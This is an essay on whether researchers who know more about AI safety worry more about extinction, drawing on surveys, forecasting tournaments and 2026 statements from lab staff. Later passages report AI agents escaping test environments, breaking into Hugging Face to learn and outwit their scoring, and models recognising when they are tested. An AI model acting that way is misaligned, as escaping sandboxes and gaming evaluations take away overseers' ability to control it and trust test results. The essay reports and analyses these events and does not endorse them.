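The clearest measure of the link between knowledge and worry in Field's paper is a correlation of −0.23 between how familiar participants said they were with the term "instrumental convergence" and how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who said they were more familiar with it were less likely to agree, but the link is weak. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that goes along with variation in the other, and here that share is only about 5%.

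If answers follow roughly a bell curve and we pick two participants at random, the one who knows the term "instrumental convergence" better will be the less dismissive of the two about 57% of the time. With no link, it would be 50%. We can therefore infer very little about how worried researchers are from whether they have read about instrumental convergence.

The true correlation could also be quite different from −0.23. With 111 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.40 to −0.05, or from a moderate relationship to almost none. If only 86 people answered both questions, the interval is about −0.42 to −0.02. The result could also be due to chance, because pairing the five key beliefs Field singles out with the four safety terms gives twenty possible correlations. Even if knowledge and belief were unrelated, about one of the twenty would look statistically significant.

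Among people who knew scalable oversight fairly well or well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. If all 111 people answered, that 15% is about four people out of 26, but a difference this large is still unlikely to be due to chance. The difference for instrumental convergence could easily be due to chance, because only about 24 people knew the term. Of those, 29% expected AIs to be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the others.

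The seven safety researchers may also be responsible for much of the overall correlation. They know the safety terms best and are by far the least dismissive, which makes the correlation much more negative. If they knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well, a rough calculation suggests that they account for about half of the −0.23, and possibly more. Among ordinary academics and engineers, the correlation might then be close to −0.1. People who study AI safety for a living can be expected to worry about it, so their worry is weak evidence of what would happen if other researchers learned the same material.

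Field describes lack of familiarity as "strongly correlated" with lower concern, but the numbers don't support the word "strongly". The results also complicate any simple claim that the best-informed participants worry most, because the most concerned were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts, and the safety researchers did worst on difficult ones such as Markov random fields.

### Whether reading about the risk changed anyone's mind

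Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better test of whether knowledge causes worry. Participants rated the nine statements, read a short text and then rated the statements again. The survey software chose the text at random from four:

- *Of Myths and Moonshine*, in which Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, summarises the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's warning about several new technologies
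- *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a vivid account of what AI may do in the near future
- an article from the magazine WIRED about blocking malicious uses of AI, which doesn't mention AGI or extinction and served as the comparison

Participants became very slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The differences between the texts were also too small, although the first three should have worried participants more than the fourth if sceptics are sceptical because nobody has shown them the arguments. Participants rated Russell's text the most convincing, but it didn't shift their views noticeably more than the others.

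Field takes this as a sign that experts' worldviews are hard to change. That may be true, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With two groups that size, we can expect a comparison of final ratings to detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's ratings before and after would help somewhat, but a shift of a quarter of a point, which would matter across a whole profession, would probably still have gone unnoticed. About a fifth of the participants had dropped out by the end of the reading, and some may have left because it annoyed them.

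The reading took less than five minutes. A researcher who spends a year on the safety literature learns far more and has time to raise objections and look for replies. So the result is evidence against the hope that a good article will convert sceptical experts, but it doesn't show how longer study would affect them.

Participants' comments suggest another reason why the texts had little effect. Several people understood the argument and thought it was bad. One objected to forecasts that just extend a line on a graph, and pointed out that the same method would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows. Another complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field selected these comments, so they don't show how common such objections were. But explaining the same argument further probably wouldn't persuade the people who made them.

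People who accept an argument about a problem don't necessarily give that problem priority either. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts showed some respondents a summary of another argument by Russell, that an advanced AI will give you exactly what you ask for and not what you want. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

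### Prior thought and seniority

Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey said how much thought they had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, though none of the AI Impacts surveys tested anyone's knowledge of safety. This is a cruder measure than Field's, since a person can think about something for years without reading about it, but the sample is about 25 times as large.

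Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median 9% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it only a little. The difference is modest and in the same direction as in Field's survey.

A table in the appendix to the same paper seems to offer much stronger evidence that knowledge produces alarm, but its figures are almost certainly wrong. It gives the share of respondents who saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome as 34% among those who had thought little about the subject and 71% among those who had thought a lot about it.

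The table covers 621 people who had thought little and 1,113 who had thought a lot, so its percentages imply that about 1,000 of them saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But Grace and colleagues report elsewhere that only 38% of all 2,704 respondents, or about 1,030, gave 10% or more. That would leave fewer than 30 such people among the remaining 970, which isn't believable. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped two cells. In the table, 41% of the people who had thought a lot saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely *good* outcome. Swapping that figure with the 71% for extremely bad outcomes makes the table consistent with the 38%. It also makes it consistent with another table, in which people who had thought more gave a higher median to extremely good outcomes (15% against 10%) and the same median to extremely bad ones (5%).

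With the swapped cells corrected, 41% of respondents who had thought a lot about advanced AI saw a serious chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. For extremely good outcomes, the shares were 71% and 68%. So people who have thought more about the subject seem slightly more likely to see a serious chance of either extreme. Grace and colleagues also warn that concern may have led people to think about the subject.

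More experienced AI researchers aren't more worried. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The share was nearly the same among widely cited researchers, at 59.0% for those with over 1,000 citations and 56.3% for those with over 10,000. Time in the field may slightly reduce worry, as the share falls to 54.4% among people with at least five years in their current field, 51.4% with ten years and 48.0% with twenty. Researchers who have been in the field longer have seen more predictions about AI fail, which might make them better at recognizing hype or slower to notice if this time is different.

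Most researchers also seem to associate worry about AI with ignorance at least as readily as with knowledge. When Grace and colleagues asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 44% answered "to a large extent" and 11% "almost entirely". The question didn't specify whose concerns it meant, so respondents may have had the general public in mind.

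### What people who work on AI safety think

People who work on AI safety are on average more worried than other AI researchers, as we would expect if safety expertise produces worry, but they disagree enormously with each other.

In August 2020, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) questioned prominent researchers in AI safety and governance for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They wrote to 135 people and 75 replied, a much higher response rate than AI Impacts gets. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. That median is no higher than the one AI Impacts later found among AI researchers in general, even though this survey used a broader definition that included futures in which humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

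A survey in May 2021 produced higher estimates. A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 responded. They estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research, and then because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and individual answers ranged from around 1% to almost 99%.

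Much of that range depended on where people worked. Respondents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute averaged about 80% on the second question, while those from OpenAI averaged about 21%. Both groups worked on long-term AI risk and presumably knew the main arguments, but they still disagreed widely. The organiser had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk in the first question above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 such respondents (58%) did.

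The most recent figures come from a February 2026 survey of people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median chance of 25%, and a mean of 34%, that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

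This is two and a half times the median of the AI researchers in December 2024, but the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the summit question wasn't limited to AI. One respondent attributed most of their estimate to the collapse of civilisation and nuclear war. Several also disagreed about what permanent disempowerment would mean. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would lose control of their future, which they thought might not be bad.

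How attendees are selected for such a meeting is a bigger problem. A reader of the results complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and an organiser accepted this as fair for an event about existential risk. The same selection happens more slowly in the field as a whole. Two students might spend a year reading everything about AI safety, after which one concludes that the risk is 30% and takes a job at a safety organisation, while the other concludes that it is 0.1% and goes back to designing image-recognition software. They would know the same amount, but only the first would be invited to the summit or counted as a safety researcher in a survey. To find out how much of the worry comes from learning, someone would have to survey students like these before they start reading and keep surveying them afterwards, including those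 who leave AI safety.

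## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

In 2022, people with excellent records of predicting world events gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts gave 3%, about eight times as much. If the best predictors are the best informed, this seems to count against the claim that the best-informed people are the most worried. But by mid-2025, some of the same people's short-term predictions could be checked, and the more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried than the rest.

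### What a superforecaster is

A superforecaster is someone whose forecasts in past tournaments were much more accurate than most people's. The psychologist Philip Tetlock pioneered the research on them. The tournament questions are mostly about politics and economics, such as whether a government will fall before a certain date, and they usually resolve within two years.

A forecasting record is harder to inflate than the self-ratings in Field's questionnaire, because forecasts are scored against what happens. It is unclear whether skill at predicting next year's elections extends to forecasts about a new technology over the rest of the century.

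### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources of risk. They forecast risks from all of these, wrote out their reasons, and then revised their forecasts in teams over several stages. Each team summarised its members' arguments, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations. Hadshar, who co-wrote the institute's summary of the AI results, reports these medians:

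| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (about 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Extinction here includes the world's population falling below 5,000. This strict definition matters because one of the main arguments for a low estimate was that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. People arguing for a higher estimate replied that an AI might use up resources that humans need, or make the planet uninhabitable without trying to kill anyone.

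The teams also disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive, but this explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high as the superforecasters'.

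Some of the gap may have little to do with AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. A reader's comment there gives the nuclear experts' median for extinction by nuclear war as 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for AI is almost the same, which suggests that knowledge of AI is not the whole reason for the AI experts' pessimism. The same selection effect may operate in both fields.

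The tournament's recruitment probably contributed too. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

Despite their low estimates, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks. The experts did the same.

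### Why the two groups didn't converge

The institute hoped that experts and superforecasters would learn from each other, but few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded from memory. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that two months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them.

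*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the tournament's peer-reviewed report, which Tetlock co-wrote, offers a less flattering explanation. People may look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. People who think the risk is tiny face the same temptation, since they are also unlikely to be proved wrong before 2100.

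The tournament seemed at first to show that better forecasters worry less. Forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in 2022, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and they were scored on how accurate these predictions were. High scorers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts.

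But that top fifth contained only five AI experts. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' views. Both groups predicted the experts' views about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so their higher scores may simply reflect familiarity with each other's opinions.

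### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

Shortly before Alexander wrote, the institute had run a project that bears on his suspicion. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Several also had strong forecasting records.

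The sceptics read a long series of essays on why this century may be decisive for humanity, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, participants had a video call with someone from the other side, and both people had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

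*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that after the debate, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for a million years. The debate explained little of even these small changes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because governments and the public had taken AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

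Ignorance of the arguments doesn't explain this result well. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would, and the sceptics named instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment among the reasons for concern. This is considerably stronger evidence than Field's experiment, in which people read for less than five minutes. If unfamiliarity with the safety literature were the main cause of scepticism, 80 hours should have shifted the median by more than 0.02 percentage points.

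However, the institute recruited sceptics who had spent months in the 2022 tournament and still put the risk below 1%, which excluded anyone the arguments had persuaded along the way. The findings therefore apply to committed, thoughtful sceptics, and a typical machine-learning researcher who has never considered the question might respond differently. Rosenberg and colleagues also say that it may take longer to acquire an understanding deeper than the ability to summarise.

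#### What they disagreed about

Participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, or questions whose answers would change their minds. The institute wanted cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring discovery by then. If the discovery would lower her estimate to 6.2%, its absence should raise it to 29.7%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 25%. A good crux has both a large chance of teaching the participant something and a large effect on her belief.

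None of the cruxes was expected to narrow the disagreement much. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The change is small partly because people who put the risk at 0.1% would contradict themselves if they also saw more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%.

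The crux still shows that the sceptics wanted a demonstration. They gave little weight to arguments with many theoretical steps but said they would revise their views if real AI systems behaved dangerously. The 2026 incidents in which frontier models broke out of their test environments are closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, although escaping from a test isn't the same as surviving and spreading outside it.

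Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median concerned participant). But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. One sceptic thought that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

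The two groups' forecasts reflected different ideas about history. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and expected humans to fare badly alongside something much more intelligent.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* thought the outcome should trouble people who are worried about AI. If an argument can't bring smart people with good forecasting records anywhere near your view, the commenter argued, it probably isn't strong enough to outweigh the fact that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This is reasonable if those records indicate how well people can forecast AI, and by 2025 there was some evidence on whether they do.

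### Who predicted AI progress better

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The AI experts had done better than the superforecasters on the AI questions, though both groups underestimated AI progress. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* to show the average probability each group gave in 2022 to what actually happened.

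| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This gives some support to people who trust AI experts over generalists. Superforecasters tend to expect slow change, which helped them in politics but made them less accurate on AI. On some other questions, though, the experts were less accurate because they expected change to come too fast. They predicted that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off on the cost of green hydrogen.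 The AI experts may therefore have understood AI better, or they may have been right because specialists generally expect rapid progress in their own field and AI happened to progress rapidly.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat either a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend.

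The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The earlier finding that good forecasters worry less came from scoring them on how well they predicted other people's opinions, and it didn't reappear when the institute scored participants against actual events. The best evidence from forecasting therefore doesn't favour either the more worried or the less worried forecasters.

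This evidence isn't conclusive, however. With only 38 questions, luck strongly affects each person's score, which tends to hide any real correlation. Few of the questions were about AI, and the four results in the table partly measure the same thing, since a model good at mathematics exams has a better chance at the Olympiad.

### The panel in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a larger and more recent source. The institute launched it in 2025 to question the same people about AI repeatedly over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

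Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates under two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

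| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute's published highlights don't include medians for superforecasters or the public on this question, or an expert figure that doesn't assume a scenario. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave the same kind of catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100 without assuming rapid progress, which is more than the 2026 panel gave with that assumption. AI improved enormously between 2022 and 2026, so it would be strange if experts had simply become less worried. More likely, the larger panel, which includes economists and others from outside AI research, has a smaller share of people who were already worried.

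The institute published all three groups' forecasts for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The public expected less harm than the specialists, at least from this kind of event. Since the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts, their low 2022 estimates for extinction evidently don't reflect a general belief that AI is safe. Those estimates may have more to do with how hard it is to kill everyone.

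Superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than experts do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that superforecasters' median year for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. Both dates may be too late, since the institute judged from recent benchmark results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

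### Predicting what the panel will say

No official statistic measures whether AI progress was "rapid", so in the panel's first survey the institute described three scenarios for 2030 and asked participants what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the closest match to what happened. It then reported the answers as though they were the probabilities of the scenarios.

The probability of a scenario is different from the share of experts expected to choose it. Suppose a panellist is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. She should answer 25% for the rapid scenario although she thinks it has no chance of happening. Readers raised the problem in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a blogger called titotal published a detailed explanation, and the institute corrected its report. A separate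 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …*, objected that participants could not answer "none of these", so someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had to count that outcome as slow.

The first problem doesn't affect the 2026 catastrophe figures, because participants gave the probability of the event directly. It partly affects the AGI dates, because the question was when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. That question is useful if the panel's later judgment is sensible. But if experts as a group share a blind spot, asking them to predict each other will reward the people who share it most completely.

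### Why extinction forecasts can't be scored

Tetlock has long doubted that anyone can forecast the distant future well. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill covers periods of up to two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research by Tetlock's team in which experts' 25-year forecasts beat simple extrapolation on some political questions but were much less accurate than their short-term forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of useful forecasts about existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

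More of the 2022 questions resolve in 2030, which will make the measure of near-term skill more reliable. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. But a group could correctly forecast every AI milestone up to 2030 and still be wrong about whether the resulting systems kill anyone.

Waiting until 2100 would hardly help settle which forecasts were better. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare them. Survival would be weak evidence, because both groups in the tournament expected it. The experts gave it a probability of 97% and the superforecasters 99.62%, so it would favour the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 1.03. Even in the adversarial collaboration, where the two sides put the risk at 20% and 0.12%, survival would favour the sceptics by only about five to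 four.

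## What prominent researchers and laboratory staff say

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could wipe out humanity. LeCun doesn't worry about this at all. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun also called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded".

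Nobody can score forecasts of extinction, and the forecasters' reputations don't settle whether everyone else should be frightened. Hinton and Bengio, who are frightened, know more about neural networks than almost anyone, but LeCun, who is not, is about as well qualified. Two Turing Award winners against one is a slim majority, so their reasons matter more than the count.

### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

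When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He had also come to believe that digital systems have an advantage over brains. A thousand copies of one model can each learn something different and then share it by exchanging the numbers that encode it, whereas people can share what they know only slowly, by talking and writing.

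Bengio gives a similar account. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes a TED talk in which he said researchers had expected AI to take "decades or centuries", but it might take only a few years. He worries most about agentic systems, which act in the world as well as answer questions. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were on the horizon.

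Both men therefore seem to have changed their minds mainly about timing. They are also better evidence than most worried researchers that knowledge can cause worry, because they were eminent long before they were alarmed and so can't have entered the field out of fear of AI. But they are only two people, and they are well-known examples partly because they changed their minds, since an eminent researcher who saw the same progress and stayed calm would rarely make the news.

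### Why LeCun and other sceptics disagree

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of AMI Labs, thinks superintelligence is much further off. The French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* summarises his reasons. In his view, language models have no common sense and don't understand the physical world, so making them bigger won't produce human-level intelligence. He thinks researchers will need a different design, and he expects AI to reach the level of a rat and then a dog before it reaches ours. That would leave time to notice and fix problems.

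He also rejects the idea that an intelligent machine would naturally try to dominate people, arguing that humans seek dominance because of how they evolved and that intelligence doesn't require it. He says engineers will give AI systems specific objectives and build in guardrails.

LeCun's argument is a good reply to the idea that AI will be power-hungry by nature, but instrumental convergence would give a system reason to resist shutdown even if it had no desire for power. His case then depends on the guardrails, which Bengio fears advanced models will get around.

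The two sides also interpret the same events differently. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, LeCun blamed the people who had failed to isolate the test properly and said the agents had done what their designers built them to do. Poor isolation explains how the agents got out. But the Czech site SMARTmania reports that outside investigators found about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test would score them and to outwit it. Software that can do this is hard to describe as a shallow text generator, although it may still be far from superintelligence.

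Other optimists rely less on predictions about technical progress. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports their argument that people averted most predicted disasters, such as widespread Y2K computer failures, by fixing the problems in time. They add that even a very powerful AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. Both points are reasonable, but the first holds only if the early failures are small enough to survive and learn from.

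Timnit Gebru, another prominent AI researcher, objects on political grounds. In the interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), she called the companies' warnings a ploy for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. LeCun suspects the same. They could be right about the companies' motives even if the danger is real.

### The July letter and the September warnings

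In July 2026, hundreds of AI company employees signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*. The signatories included Amodei, his fellow Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The letter is more cautious than some descriptions of it, such as the Los Angeles Times's, which says it urges the US government to coordinate a global slowdown. In the passage that Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* quotes, the signatories wrote that society may need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks, develop safeguards and strengthen oversight. They warned that competition makes it hard for any company to do this alone. Someone could agree with this passage without wanting a slowdown yet.

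The warnings became much blunter on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

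Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces Hubinger's post, in which he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He considered the risk from present chatbots low.

Coxon's "end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. The Los Angeles Times distinguishes the two deadlines in its article but confuses them in the summary above it, which reports that Anthropic researchers give a 10% chance of extinction "this decade".

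On 9 September Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade didn't seem an unreasonable estimate, but that nobody knows how to estimate it. In August he had given a range of 10–20% and said that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). The 10% figure was already in the news by September, so Hinton's answer looks more like an endorsement of Hubinger's guess than an independent estimate.

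Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, gave no percentage but said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). His warning is more urgent than Hubinger's, but it is about loss of control rather than extinction.

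Other laboratory staff were less certain, or worried for different reasons. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know how likely literal extinction was, but thought humanity would need luck to avoid every bad outcome at the current pace. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June over its contract with the US military, backed Coxon. Shapira reports in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that Turner nonetheless thinks alignment research is going better than expected. Turner was once among the most highly rated contributors to LessWrong, so his worry, unlike Hinton's, may partly reflect the selection effect that the commenter there described.

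The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), but thought some of Coxon's claims were speculative and outside his expertise. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected the warning.

### The Palisade interviews

In late September Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the abilities and motivations of AI systems, published video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety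 risk*. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wouldn't guess whether AI would cure cancer, take every job or kill everyone.

The interviewees also said that laboratories celebrate the people who build new models more than those who urge caution. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that before she left in 2024 the company was becoming more divided into separate teams, which made it harder to influence the direction of the technology. Nanda said he would leave DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk.

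Palisade admits that its sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade also broadly agrees with Coxon. When SMARTmania wrote about the project, Palisade had released 12 of its 22 interviews, and the only interviewee among those 12 from Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, a former employee.

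### What insiders can tell us

The AI Impacts survey leaves a gap at the leading laboratories that testimony from their staff can partly fill. These staff work with unreleased models and hear what colleagues plan to build. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models which recognise when someone is testing them are "just a daily fact" of the work. If that is right, a model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

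But Coxon revealed less about secret systems than the reaction to his posts might suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic had already announced that their models had broken out of tests. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. Marcus thought the valuable part of Coxon's thread was what it showed about how people at the two companies think. Coxon's three years at the companies qualify him to report this, but give him much less of an advantage in predicting what a superintelligence would do.

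A personal sacrifice also makes a warning more believable because it shows that the person is sincere, though a sincere person can still be mistaken. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly, so it is unlikely that he was trying to promote either company. Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival, but saying this is much easier than doing it. Mary Phuong of DeepMind was unusually frank about her own financial interest. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that she told viewers of her Palisade interview they should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

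Testimony can't show how common a view is. Suppose the leading laboratories employ 5,000 researchers in total and only 2% think AI could soon cause extinction. Those 100 people could easily have produced all of September's posts and interviews. If 60% held that view, the posts and interviews could look the same, because most people don't discuss their fears on X or volunteer for a video.

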